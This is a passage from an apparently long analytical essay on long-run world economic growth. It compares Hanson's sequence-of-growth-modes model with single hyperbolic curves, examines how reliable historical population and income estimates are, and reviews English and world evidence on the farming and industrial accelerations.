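The best-known attempt to fit separate modes is the economist Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000). It uses 54 estimates of world product going back two million years, mostly from the economic historian Brad De Long, and measures output by the number of people it could have supported at subsistence. For the distant past, Hanson replaced De Long's figures with about 10,000 people at 2 million BCE and half a million around 750,000 BCE. Roodman later noticed that the source of the second number seems to contain an arithmetic error, since its figures for land area and density give nearly 10 million. The growth rate for the earliest mode is therefore very rough.

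Hanson first modelled world product as a sum of exponentials. Every mode is present from the beginning, but the fast ones start tiny. A slow mode dominates until a faster one outgrows it, and total growth then settles near the new rate. This version needed four terms. Three had natural names, but the other, with a doubling time of 58 years, seemed only to smooth the change from farming to industry.

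The version Hanson prefers drops that term and lets each change be sudden or gradual. It combines two modes, x and y, like this:

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1, this is the ordinary sum. With a very large a, only the larger mode counts, so growth switches abruptly when one overtakes the other. As a approaches 0, the change gets extremely slow. The fitted value of a is 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry.

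| Mode | Doubling time in the sum | Became the largest term | Doubling time in the preferred version | Became the largest term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson attributes the difference between the two changes to whether the new mode competed with the old one. Farmers and hunters wanted the same land and labour, so farming pushed hunting aside. Industry and farming helped each other, because better farming released workers for factories and factories made better farm equipment. On this account, the industrial mode would take centuries to show its full speed. In a later essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson describes the world economy as still moving from a doubling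 time of about 15 years towards one of six.

For the industrial era, the formula is better understood as a flexible way to draw a gradual rise in growth than as a description of parts of the economy. With a at 0.094, total output at the moment when industry equals farming is 2^(1/0.094) times either of them, or about 1,600 times. If the modes were an old sector and a new sector whose outputs added up to the total, it would be only twice either one.

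Hanson suggests that faster modes may have taken so long to appear because each was impossible until the economy reached a certain size, density or level of technology. Alternatively, there may be more attempts to find a new mode in a larger economy. Either way, growth depends on the economy's size, as it does under idea feedback, but the effect comes in bursts.

### From past jumps to a doubling time of weeks

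To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumes that future changes will resemble past ones in how much faster the new mode is and how much the economy grows before it arrives.

The preferred version estimates the next mode's speed from three past speedups. Industry doubles output about 145 times as fast as farming did, and farming doubled it about 245 times as fast as hunting. Hunting, in turn, was about 155 times as fast as evolution, measured by the size of the largest animal brains, which doubled roughly every 34 million years. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios shows that the next mode would double output every 2.3, 1.3 or 2.1 weeks.

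The plain sum doesn't show this close agreement. Its four successive speed-ups imply a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. It uses the same data and fits nearly as well overall, so the forecast ranges from under three weeks to four years depending on how one models the change from farming to industry. It is also uncertain whether brain growth belongs in the comparison. Hanson acknowledges that it isn't obviously growth in world product, and without it there are only two speed-ups on which to base a forecast.

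The timing is even less certain. Hunting doubled world product 8.9 times, and farming doubled it 7.6 times. If industry lasted for as many doublings as either one, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting doublings gives 2067 or 2075, and the comparison with brains gives 2072 or 2120. Hanson also worked through an example in which the new mode first has a noticeable effect in 2041. In 2040 it raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of the usual rate. By 2047, if nothing stops it, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

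The wording of the forecast varies between versions of the paper. In the May 2000 revision, Hanson forecasts a doubling time in weeks and calls a dramatic change within the century "likely". In another version's abstract, he keeps the three modes, says that each grew about a hundred times as fast as the last, and concludes that this "weakly suggests" a doubling time in days. The numbers agree, since 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is 9 to 16 days, but "weakly" describes the evidence better. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson forecasts that the economy will be doubling every month or faster within a century or so.

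### Comparing them with the record

Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the preferred version, compared with 10% for the best single hyperbolic curve, which reached infinity in 2004. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who commented on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, objects to this kind of comparison because a model with more parameters can match more possible histories, which makes it less impressive that it matches the real one. Even if modes in general are as plausible as a smooth curve, any particular set of rates, dates and transition speeds is much less plausible.

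Hanson's versions are considerably more flexible than Roodman's equation. Each has eight adjustable parameters, while Roodman's has four, one of which only sets the size of the shocks. A fair test therefore has to look for something the smooth curve gets wrong for reasons other than having fewer parameters.

The next table compares growth before 1500 with growth in the two models. It calculates output by multiplying the population estimates in Kremer's series by Maddison's incomes per person. For the single curve, it uses the line to 2047 without shocks.

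| Period | Growth in the data | Single curve to 2047 | Hanson's preferred version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 1.25-fold | 2.6-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 40-fold | 9-fold | 32-fold |
| 1–1500 CE | 3-fold | 11-fold | 3.3-fold |

Between 5000 BCE and 1500, output in the data doubled about every 940 years both before and after the year 1, so growth did not accelerate on average, although it varied a good deal within each period. The single curve stays within a factor of about two of the actual size of the economy, so it looks like a good fit on a graph covering 12,000 years. But the curve implies that growth rose steadily through the farming era, and these estimates don't show that rise.

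Christiano reached the opposite conclusion by starting earlier. Output grew about fivefold from the year 1 to 1700. At that rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years, which is far too much, so growth must have sped up at some point. This is right, but the table suggests that growth sped up around 5000 BCE, when farming was spreading, and again in the last two centuries of Christiano's period. He also points out that the result depends heavily on the estimate for the year 1. If output only doubled between then and 1500, the implied earlier growth falls from 13,000-fold to 100-fold. Ancient population figures are uncertain enough for this difference to matter.

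After 1500, the single curve and the separate growth modes differ little. The fits imply these yearly growth rates.

| Year | Single curve to 2047 | Sum of four exponentials | Hanson's preferred version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1700 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1800 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| 1900 | 1.2% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 3.8% | 4.5% | 5.0% |
| 2026 | 8.5% | 4.6% | 5.7% |
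| 2040 | 26% | 4.6% | 6.1% |

Hanson's preferred industrial mode is a smooth acceleration that lasts for centuries. Someone who saw only the rates up to 1900 would struggle to tell which column came from separate modes. The two curves differ mainly after that, when one heads for infinity and the other levels off at a doubling every 6.3 years, or growth of 11.6% a year.

World growth in 2025 was 3.5%, by the International Monetary Fund's figures, so all three columns are now too high. De Long's series includes an allowance for new and better goods that adds about 0.7 percentage points a year after 1800. Subtracting this from Hanson's two columns leaves 3.9% for the sum and 5.0% for the preferred version in 2026. The plain sum, in which industrial growth has already stopped accelerating, comes closest. It also did better when Hanson tested the two versions using only data up to 1900. It predicted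 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, against 37-fold in the full series. The preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the change to industry 40 years too late.

This weakens the forecast of a doubling time in weeks, which starts from a doubling time of 6.3 years that the world economy has never reached. The latest doubling took 19 years. From there, a jump as large as the one from hunting to farming would give a doubling time of about four weeks, and one as large as the 48-fold jump from farming to today's rate would give about five months. Either would still be extraordinary, but the precision of Hanson's range depends on the 6.3-year figure, which growth over the last 25 years has not supported.

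Garfinkel gives these curves less weight than Christiano does. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he argues that foragers, farmers and industrial societies grew by such different means that it would be surprising if a model with one variable and a few fixed parameters worked for all of them. Christiano accepts this for the arrival of farming. If total food is what people find plus what they make, growth should change when they start to make more than they find. He is less persuaded about industry. Garfinkel lists seven ways industrial economies differ from older ones, and Christiano replies that seven causes would produce a gradual change unless something made them all happen together. Garfinkel thinks they did happen together, within a few centuries, whatever the reason.

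The figures above are fairly strong evidence that farming brought a distinct change in growth, but the evidence that industry did is mixed. In Roodman's test, nineteenth-century growth was too fast to fit a single curve, and Roodman has since said that growth may be best seen as episodic. But if the industrial change took three or four centuries, whether to call it a jump or an acceleration is partly a matter of wording.

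### Whether repeated modes also end in a singularity

Roodman doubts that replacing the single curve with separate modes would make the future less extreme. If new modes keep arriving, each far faster than the last, the economy still reaches infinite size in finite time. At the rates in Hanson's preferred version, a mode in which the economy doubles every two weeks would last eight doublings, or about four months. The next mode would finish in less than a day, and all later modes soon after. Averaged over the jumps, the growth rate would rise with the size of the economy about as it does when B is 0.9.

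A hyperbolic curve implies future acceleration, but a series of past growth modes implies another only if the pattern continues. Hanson considers an infinite series unreasonable and expects the economy to hit physical limits within a few decades of another jump. Roodman gives significant weight to the possibility that there will be no more jumps. In the Cold Takes article *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky finds no strong reason to expect the modes to follow a regular pattern, and treats Hanson's extrapolation as a best guess in case they do. He thinks either description is enough to make a growth explosion this century plausible, though the case is somewhat weaker with modes.

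### Counting in centuries or in doublings

We can also estimate the chance of another acceleration without either model, using only how often accelerations have happened. There have been two great accelerations in about 12,000 years, which implies a chance of about 1.7% per century, or little more than 1% between now and 2100.

GWP doubled about fifteen and a half times over the same period, so there was about one acceleration for every eight doublings. Under the conventional outlook, the economy grows sixfold by 2100, or 2.6 doublings, which makes the chance of another acceleration by then nearly 30%. The same two accelerations over the same period therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20, depending only on whether time is measured in years or in doublings.

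Counting by doublings is easier to justify than counting by centuries. If accelerations come from things that people discover or build, a century in which billions of people are at work offers more opportunities than one with a few million. The rate per doubling also depends less on where the count begins. Starting just before farming raises the estimated rate because it leaves out the very long wait before farming began. If we start two million years ago, as Hanson does, the rate per century falls to 0.01%, more than a hundred times lower. The rate per doubling falls only from one in eight to about one in thirteen, which still gives an 18% chance of another acceleration by 2100.

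By Hanson's count, another acceleration is already due. Industry had produced at least 9.2 doublings by 2000, more than hunting or farming did. However, about two of those come from De Long's allowance for new goods. Without them, industry had gone through roughly seven, and the next acceleration was not yet late. Calling an acceleration due also assumes that modes have a typical length, which two completed examples can't establish. If an acceleration is equally likely during each doubling, a long wait doesn't make one more likely.

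Christiano prefers a rule of this sort, with a significant chance of acceleration in each doubling, but he adds that decades without acceleration should raise our estimate of the chance of stagnation. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy addresses how much they should raise it, using an argument he calls the ignorance perspective. He argues that even if we don't trust any detailed explanation of why growth rose in the past or why it has been steady since 1900, we know that it has risen a great deal, and 120 steady years are too few to rule out another large rise.

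Measuring time in doublings of the economy supports Davidson here. At about 3% growth a year, the economy doubles roughly five times in 120 years. If one doubling in eight brings an acceleration, there is about an even chance of getting through five without any. So we would often see a century of steady growth even if another jump were still to come.

The same years fit the single curve much less well. With a B of 0.55, five doublings should have raised the growth rate almost sevenfold, from 3% a year to about 20%. If the curve described growth before 1900, something has since kept growth from following it. One participant in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* argued that steady growth is stronger evidence against a hyperbolic curve when it comes late in the record, because the same number of years then contains more doublings.

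## How far the historical data can be trusted

Whether past growth is better described by a single accelerating curve or by separate growth modes depends largely on how fast the world grew between the arrival of farming and about 1700. Population counts were rare then, and economists take their figures from a few books and databases, most of which copy from one another. The compilers often had to decide what growth had probably looked like before they could give a figure.

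### Counts, inferences and guesses

Most of Kremer's population figures come from the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. Angus Maddison also used the atlas heavily for the centuries before 1500. Another common source is HYDE, a Dutch database of past population and land use. Newberry's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* describes HYDE as essentially identical to the atlas, apart from better recent figures and some regional estimates.

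The U.S. Census Bureau lists the main published estimates of world population, and even for 1950 they range from 2.4 to 2.56 billion. McEvedy and Jones's totals are fairly close to the earlier ones, but Guinnane (2021) points out in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that this agreement largely results from how the totals were made, so comparing these sources is not much of a check.

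| Period | Main basis of the world totals | HYDE's margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Since 1950 | Censuses in most countries | 1% in 2000 |
| 1800–1950 | Censuses in some countries, estimates elsewhere | 10% in 1800, 5% in 1900 |
| 1500–1800 | Births and deaths in a few countries, guesses for most | 25% in 1700 |
| 1–1500 | Some Roman and Chinese censuses, guesses for most places | 75% in the year 1, 50% in 850 |
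| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | Assumed densities and growth rates | 95% in 10,000 BCE |

The margins are partly the compilers' own judgement, and they also give a wider set that is twice as large.

A good estimate of a past population needs detailed records. For England, the historians E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield started from the 1841 census and worked backwards to 1541, adding deaths, subtracting births and adjusting for migration with rougher estimates. Very few countries have the records for this. McEvedy and Jones gave populations for Burma back to 400 BCE, although they had a count of houses from 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871. They assumed that Afghanistan had half as many people as Iran in every year before 1900. Guinnane found that they used the same growth between the years 1 and 1000 for 35% of countries.

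Rounding adds further errors. The atlas has Portugal growing from 900,000 people in 1400 to 1.25 million in 1500, an increase of 39%. McEvedy and Jones's rounding rules alone mean that the unrounded increase could be anything from 19% to 58%.

### Almost ten thousand years from one paragraph

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel reports that Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The method is fairly clear from a summary of McEvedy and Jones's account by EPFL, a Swiss university. In that account, world population started at about four million, grew by half in the fifth millennium BCE, and then doubled every thousand years until 1000 BCE. Kremer's table gives 7, 14, 27 and 50 million people at the start of successive millennia from 4000 BCE, which is about what doubling every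 thousand years would produce.

The steady growth that makes farming look like a separate growth mode is therefore at least partly an assumption. For the time before farming, the data may instead be biased toward accelerating growth. Kremer took his figures for that period from a 1960 article by the ecologist Edward Deevey, who assumed that the area people lived in had grown steadily for a million years. Combined with Deevey's assumptions about density, this guarantees that growth accelerates. McEvedy and Jones's estimates for the period rely partly on how densely gorillas live today.

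Kremer considered whether the compilers of the population estimates had a model in mind. As far as he could tell, they expected population to jump after a major invention and then level off, which should make his theory harder to confirm. Random errors should have the same effect. If a population figure is too low, growth over the next interval looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly, while his theory predicts that they grow slowly.

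This defence is reasonable for random errors, but many of the errors are not random. McEvedy and Jones often estimated how many people an economy could support and used that number as its population. Kremer's model assumes that technology determines population, so using these figures partly assumes the relation he wanted to test.

### Incomes calculated from populations

Hanson's figures for total output come from De Long, who had Maddison's estimates of income per person only from 1820 onwards. To calculate earlier incomes, De Long fitted a relation between income and population growth and applied it to Kremer's population series. An error in population therefore affects output twice, through the number of people and through their estimated income. Because Hanson's output figures depend on Kremer's population series, the two sets of results for the farming era are not independent.

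One of De Long's alternative series follows Maddison's assumptions. Income per person stays near subsistence until 1500. From then until 1820, it stays constant in Asia and Africa, grows by 0.1% a year in Latin America and Eastern Europe, and by 0.2% a year in Western Europe. Newberry rejects this series because its assumptions largely determine the result. De Long's main method is less arbitrary, but it applies a relation from the industrial era to people who lived thousands of years earlier.

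### One number in the year 1

McEvedy and Jones estimated that 170 million people were alive in the year 1. In a passage that Guinnane quotes, they defended this number partly by arguing that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they thought described population growth.

Kremer counts the doubling of average growth after the year 1 as evidence of early acceleration, but this doubling depends heavily on the population estimate for that year. Christiano, summarising Garfinkel's review, notes that an error of a factor of 1.5 would matter and that real errors could easily be much larger. The next table shows growth recalculated from Kremer's series with only the year 1 population changed.

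| Population in the year 1 | Growth per year from 10,000 BCE | Growth per year from 5000 BCE | Growth per year from 1 to 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million (too high by a factor of 1.5) | 0.033% | 0.062% | 0.098% |
| 170 million (original) | 0.037% | 0.071% | 0.073% |
| 255 million (too low by a factor of 1.5) | 0.042% | 0.079% | 0.047% |

If the population in the year 1 was 255 million, growth barely rises afterwards, and if it was about 277 million, growth doesn't rise at all. Even the original figures show almost no acceleration if the comparison starts in 5000 BCE. So growth seems to speed up in Kremer's comparison because of McEvedy and Jones's estimate for the year 1, which they chose partly because it suited steady growth.

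Garfinkel tested whether growth was accelerating before the Industrial Revolution, but the estimate of B was very uncertain. With data ending in 1700, it ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5, which is consistent with both exponential growth and considerable acceleration. The real uncertainty is larger, because this range assumes the population figures are correct. Garfinkel therefore gives the result little weight.

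### Counting people by what they left behind

Archaeologists can also estimate populations without relying on the atlas. Living things take in radioactive carbon, which decays after they die, so archaeologists can estimate the age of charcoal or bone by measuring how much is left. They collect all the dated material from a region, spread each date over its range of possible years, and add up the results. After correcting for older material that has disappeared, they treat the height of the curve as a measure of relative population.

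Correcting for lost material can affect population estimates as much as the data do. Suppose the population never changes and a third of all surviving material disappears every thousand years. Each millennium will then seem to have left 50% more remains than the one before, as if the population had grown by 0.04% a year, which is about the average rate in Kremer's series before the year 1. The amount of material also depends on where archaeologists dig and how people lived. Newberry concludes that the method can support some estimates for particular regions and times, but that the record is too patchy for a world total.

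Garfinkel reviewed published radiocarbon curves for several regions. Most showed a short burst of very fast population growth, which the researchers often attributed to the start of intensive farming. In many cases the population then stayed roughly level or fell. Over the few thousand years around a burst, average growth was about as fast as the usual estimates for the years 1 to 1500. This is weak evidence against steady acceleration, since similar growth had apparently happened thousands of years earlier.

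Christiano had two objections:

- **The method may fail when it matters most.** He doubts that radiocarbon dates can track population growth while people are changing how they live and what they make. The arrival of farming is exactly such a period, because settled people leave different remains from people who move around.
- **The bursts could be chance.** Christiano had simulated growth that accelerated smoothly apart from random shocks, and individual runs looked much like the radiocarbon curves. The bursts also came at different times in different regions, with no single event behind them.

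Garfinkel replied that intensive farming was the common cause but began at different times. He was unsure, though, whether archaeologists could identify its start independently or were applying the label wherever population took off, which would make the explanation circular. He thought there was about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data can't help at all in choosing between the two views. Roodman was more impressed, and called this evidence of distinct regional accelerations his favourite part of the review.

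Researchers make genetic estimates of past population sizes by working out roughly when mutations in people alive today arose. One such study, which Newberry cites, found that population grew five times as fast after the invention of farming as in earlier expansions of hunter-gatherers. However, Newberry considers the method too crude for estimating world population, and neither Christiano nor Garfinkel puts much trust in it here.

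### The Chinese censuses

Christiano thinks only the Chinese population series should count as evidence on its own. China has by far the longest run of official counts. Deng's *Fact or Fiction?* (2003) lists 104 censuses between 2 CE and 1911. Officials used them to collect taxes and recruit soldiers, and villagers took turns keeping the local registers.

The population series that economists use for China leaves out much of the information in the censuses. In 1960 the demographer John Durand selected about two dozen of them, which removed many of the violent swings in population. McEvedy and Jones then drew an even smoother curve. Deng suspects that they applied a European pattern to China, and argues that throwing out primary records because they look odd is indefensible.

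Deng makes a good case that the officials were competent, but they could still have undercounted. Families have reasons to avoid a register used for taxes or conscription, and a change in the tax rules can look like a change in population. For some dates after 1350, the official figures and modern estimates differ by as much as 200 million people. Deng also accepts that some of the counts from about 1650 to 1750 don't make sense.

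Christiano expects Roodman's curve to fit the Chinese series better than a few exponentials joined together, once both models allow for errors in the data. He didn't report a formal test. Swings as large as those in the censuses would make it hard for any test to detect a slow rise in the growth rate.

### What Christiano and Garfinkel still disagree about

Christiano provisionally accepts Garfinkel's main point, that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too poor to show whether growth was accelerating. But he points out that removing them also removes some of the best evidence against acceleration. The remaining data show a large rise in growth over the whole record and a clear rise after 1500, and Christiano thinks a continuous process is the simplest explanation for both.

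Garfinkel doesn't think the data after 1500 can settle the question, because a transition lasting several centuries would produce much the same data. The figures are also still poor. He recalls that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. The voyages to the Americas also brought potatoes and maize to the Old World, which may have caused a one-off surge in population.

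Even that explanation is hard to check. The economists Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian used figures from McEvedy and Jones's atlas to find that potatoes had increased population. But the atlas combines many African countries into regions, and Nunn and Qian's dataset split these regions back into countries, giving every country in a region the same growth rate. When Guinnane left out these countries, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

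Garfinkel's preferred alternative to steady acceleration is messier than Hanson's growth modes. Within each era, growth may have risen and fallen irregularly below some rough maximum, which was higher for farmers than for foragers and higher still for industrial societies. He considers this at least about as plausible as a noisy version of the accelerating curve. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to assume when the data are poor, because Garfinkel gives historians' accounts of how economies changed as much weight as simplicity.

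### New curves through old numbers

More recent work has fitted new curves to much the same estimates. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, covers the period from 10,000 BCE to 2023 with the equation

(dN/dt)/N = 1/T + N/C

where N is population and T and C are constants. In a small population the first term dominates, so growth is almost exponential. As population rises, the second term takes over and growth becomes hyperbolic, with B close to 1.

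For the years before 1700, the constant T is 2,800 years, which means population growth of at least 0.036% a year. (The abstract gives 2,080, but only 2,800 agrees with the other constants.) Growth is roughly exponential until 3000 BCE and then gradually accelerates. On its own, this curve would give a world population of only 800 million today and would not reach infinity until 3130. A second, faster curve fits the data from 1700 to 2000 and reaches infinity in 2030. The two curves cross in 1693, when the number of people added per year roughly quadruples.

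This result partly supports both sides, because growth accelerates slowly before 1700 and then jumps. But the data before 1800 come from HYDE, so the early exponential growth may only reflect its compilers' assumptions. The date of the jump is also less precise than it looks, because 1693 is where two fitted curves meet. In Kremer's series, population grew by 0.25% a year in the sixteenth century, almost three times the slower curve's rate for 1693. Yakovenko attributes the jump to fossil fuels and the start of the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel notes that coal mattered little before the nineteenth century.

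Other researchers find different breaks in similar data.

- Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, find two early periods of exponential growth, with the rate rising about 4.5-fold around 5500 BCE. Population then levels off for more than 500 years in Roman times, before growth resumes and accelerates. Their 206 data points come from numerically filtering older estimates, so they contain much less independent information than the number suggests.
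- Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, divides the record into three hyperbolic periods and finds no take-off at the Industrial Revolution.

Extending such curves forward is even less reliable. Yakovenko avoids an infinite population by bending the curve into a peak at the date of the singularity, which gives a maximum of 8.23 billion in 2030. The curve is almost symmetrical around that date, so it shows population falling to 5.8 billion by 2062. The United Nations' 2024 projection puts the peak in the mid-2080s. Bradshaw et al. (2026) fitted another curve and got a population of 11.7 to 12.4 billion between 2067 and 2076.

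Yakovenko's forecast is the least plausible of these. The world had 8.06 billion people in 2023, and if the population grew 0.7% a year from then, it would pass the forecast maximum in 2026. The shape of the peak also comes from a mathematical method for avoiding an infinite population, with no separate account of births and deaths.

### What the figures can decide

We can test how much the errors matter by applying HYDE's error margins to Kremer's population figures. The rise in growth after 1700 is smallest if we use the lowest population for the year 1, the highest for 1700 and the lowest for 1900. Population then grows 0.17% a year before 1700 and 0.35% a year over the next two centuries. Growth still doubles in this case, so the rise around the Industrial Revolution is secure.

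The same test can't show whether growth had been rising before then. Depending on which errors we assume in the data, average growth from the year 1 to 1700 could have been ten times as fast as in the previous 10,000 years, or only a third as fast. The data are therefore consistent with a long acceleration, with steady growth after farming arrived, and with growth that slowed for many centuries.

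Karnofsky, on Cold Takes, calls the historical record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration. The record is too ambiguous to give much support to the idea of a long acceleration. Kremer's feedback between population and technology may have operated throughout the farming era, but evidence for it has to come mainly from particular places where historians can measure output and trace what changed.

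## What happened when farming and industry raised growth

World totals are too uncertain to show how growth rose, but both accelerations left local evidence. Archaeologists have the remains of early crops, and historians have English wages, rents and parish registers. These give a better idea of what changed each time, where it began, how long it took and whether people at the time could have predicted it.

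### Farming began in many places and took over slowly

People domesticated plants and animals independently in at least eleven regions, according to *Let’s go fishing*, a study of how small-scale societies get their food. *Advances in Genomics Approaches Shed Light on Crop Domestication* lists the Fertile Crescent, China, Mesoamerica, the Andes, sub-Saharan Africa, eastern North America and Near Oceania, which includes New Guinea, among the places where this happened. The first cereals that differ visibly from wild ones are 11,000 to 12,000 years old, but people were cultivating wild cereals before then.

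The shift to farming was very slow even where it began. *Resilience at the Transition to Agriculture*, a study of an early settlement in Iran, cites evidence that domestication took up to 2,000 years and had no single centre within the Fertile Crescent. Maize took longer. People in Mexico began domesticating it about 9,000 years ago, and a partly domesticated form reached South America some 2,500 years later. Farmers there finished domesticating it in several places between 6,500 and 4,000 years ago.

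Farming was also a tiny part of the world economy for millennia. Extending Hanson's sum of exponentials back from 4700 BCE, when farming became the largest term, puts farming at little more than 1% of output in 10,000 BCE. A perfect census taken once a century at that time would have found the population growing by about 0.14% between counts. Nobody could have predicted the later growth from that trend.

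Farming produced more food from each hectare, and most of the extra food fed a larger population. In Kremer's figures, population grew about a hundred times as fast between 10,000 BCE and the year 1 as it had over the previous million years. Income per person stayed close to subsistence in Maddison's estimates, which are largely assumptions. In *The World Economy* (2001), Maddison writes that output per worker probably fell a good deal as farmers moved from forest plots to irrigation and several crops a year.

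Population can grow much faster with hardly any rise in income. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates that in pre-modern England, a doubling of real income raised population growth by 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. If early farmers responded similarly, the population growth of 0.037% a year in Kremer's series would have required incomes just 4% to 9% above the level at which population stays constant. Medieval England is a poor guide to the Neolithic, but the calculation shows why we shouldn't expect the first acceleration to have made people noticeably richer.

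Researchers know much more about where and when farming began than about why. *Human-Plant Coevolution* lists climate change, new ways of thinking, social competition and population growth among the proposed causes. New Guinea counts against the idea that farming needed a large population nearby. The timing favours climate, because domesticated plants appeared in widely separated regions soon after the last ice age. If a warmer climate made farming possible everywhere, the separate origins are less independent than they seem, and may all be responses to one event that had nothing to do with the size of the economy.

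### English growth before the steam engine

Industrial growth began in one part of the world, and its early stages are easier to follow. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated English productivity, meaning output for given amounts of land, labour and capital, mainly from wages and population. If technology doesn't change, wages fall when more people work the same land and rise when fewer do.

England followed this pattern for three centuries. Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved the population and real wages rose. As the population recovered, wages fell again. In 1630, wages and population were both almost exactly what they had been in 1300, which would have been impossible if productivity had grown much in between. During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together.

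Bouscasse and colleagues put productivity growth in England at zero before 1600, 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade, or only half a percent a year, from 1810 to 1860. Total output grew much faster because the population more than tripled, from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860.

In earlier centuries, such a rise in population would have forced wages down, but land had now become less of a constraint. Energy had come from firewood and from food for people and animals, all of which took land to grow, and coal-burning steam engines removed that limit. Before 1760, 1% more land would have raised output by 0.54%, and by 1860, by 0.29%. When Bouscasse and colleagues instead held land's importance constant, productivity had to grow by 16% a decade after 1800 to explain the same wages. So about two-thirds of what appears to be faster invention in this simpler calculation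 comes from land mattering less.

Other historians' estimates differ. Gregory Clark's series has productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas Bouscasse and colleagues find that it was 95% higher in 1850 than in 1500. An error in Clark's better-known series makes productivity drop sharply in the 1540s, which explains part of the gap. Robert Allen estimates a rise of 162% for farming alone. Stephen Broadberry and others find slow growth in output per person from 1270 onwards.

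The starting date of 1600 holds under several changes to the wage and population data. Zero growth before then is less certain. The estimate allows for anything from a 1% fall to a 1% rise per decade, which includes the slow growth that Kremer's population figures imply for 1200 to 1500. The English record therefore doesn't rule out a very gradual acceleration in the Middle Ages. It is better evidence against explanations that start too late. Productivity had already been growing for almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament against the Crown and which economists have often credited for the growth.

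### World growth from 1700 to 1900

English growth took a long time to raise average income worldwide. Broadberry and Fukao, in *The Cambridge Economic History of the Modern World*, report that world income per person fell during the eighteenth century. Between 1700 and 1800 it rose from $1,513 to $2,097 in Britain but fell from $1,089 to $654 in China, which had far more people.

The table combines their income figures with Kremer's population series. The last row is rougher and relies on figures from HumanProgress, a website on living standards. Those figures, based on Maddison's work, show world income per person rising from $1,140 to $2,180 over the nineteenth century.

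| Period | Population growth per year | Growth in income per person | Growth in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1750 | 0.3% | −0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1750–1800 | 0.4% | −0.1% | 0.4% |
| 1800–1870 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 1870–1900 | 0.7% | about 1.4% | about 2% |

After 1750, the growth rate more than doubled from each period to the next, although the size of the economy did not. Measured this way, B was between 1.5 and 2, far above the 0.55 that Roodman estimates for the whole record. This agrees with Roodman's finding that nineteenth-century growth was surprisingly fast compared with what a single curve would predict.

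AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports that the industrial revolution looks almost perfectly on trend when the doubling time of gross world product is plotted against its level on logarithmic scales. AI Impacts calls the analysis very crude and takes no view on whether the departure was drastic. A graph that covers thousands of years and many orders of magnitude can easily hide a century in which growth was two or three times the trend rate.

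None of this would have been visible in 1750. Someone with good figures for the whole world would have seen almost no growth and falling average incomes. When Malthus published his theory of population in 1798, it was still a fair description of nearly all of history. Mokyr (2018) describes growth as slow, intermittent and reversible for about 97% of the recorded past.

### Earlier spells of growth that ended

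China grew steadily for a century or more before England did. Between the eighth and thirteenth centuries, and especially under the Song dynasty, Chinese income per person rose by about a third, according to Maddison. Farmers moved into the swampy land south of the Yangtze and planted quick-ripening rice from Vietnam, which allowed more than one crop a year. The share of the population living there rose from a quarter to over three-quarters. Productivity grew less than income because the new methods took more work. Song ironmakers also burned coal, so having coal and knowing how to use it didn't guarantee an industrial revolution.

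The Dutch Republic came closer to sustained growth. Broadberry and Fukao put Dutch income per person at $1,119 in 1500 and $2,049 in 1600, a rise of 83%. The Dutch had windmills, canals, specialised farms and a merchant fleet about as large as those of England, France and Germany combined. By 1700, only 40% of their workers were in agriculture, but income per person had fallen to $1,620. In 1800 it was still slightly below its 1600 level.

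Historians disagree about the timing of this decline. Maddison estimates that Dutch income fell by a sixth between 1700 and 1820, while Broadberry and Fukao's more recent figures show a fall in the seventeenth century and a recovery in the eighteenth. Maddison blames British and French competition, backed by war and by laws that shut Dutch ships out of trade. On this account, Dutch growth depended partly on commercial dominance, which rivals could take away.

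Population growth also explains why such gains could last for centuries and still fade. In the English estimates, population responds so slowly that productivity growth of 3% a decade would eventually double real wages, even in a Malthusian economy. Once productivity stops growing, the gains take one to four centuries to shrink by half. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest that this fits the golden ages of Greece, Rome, Song China, the Islamic world and Holland, which other economists have cited as evidence against Malthus.

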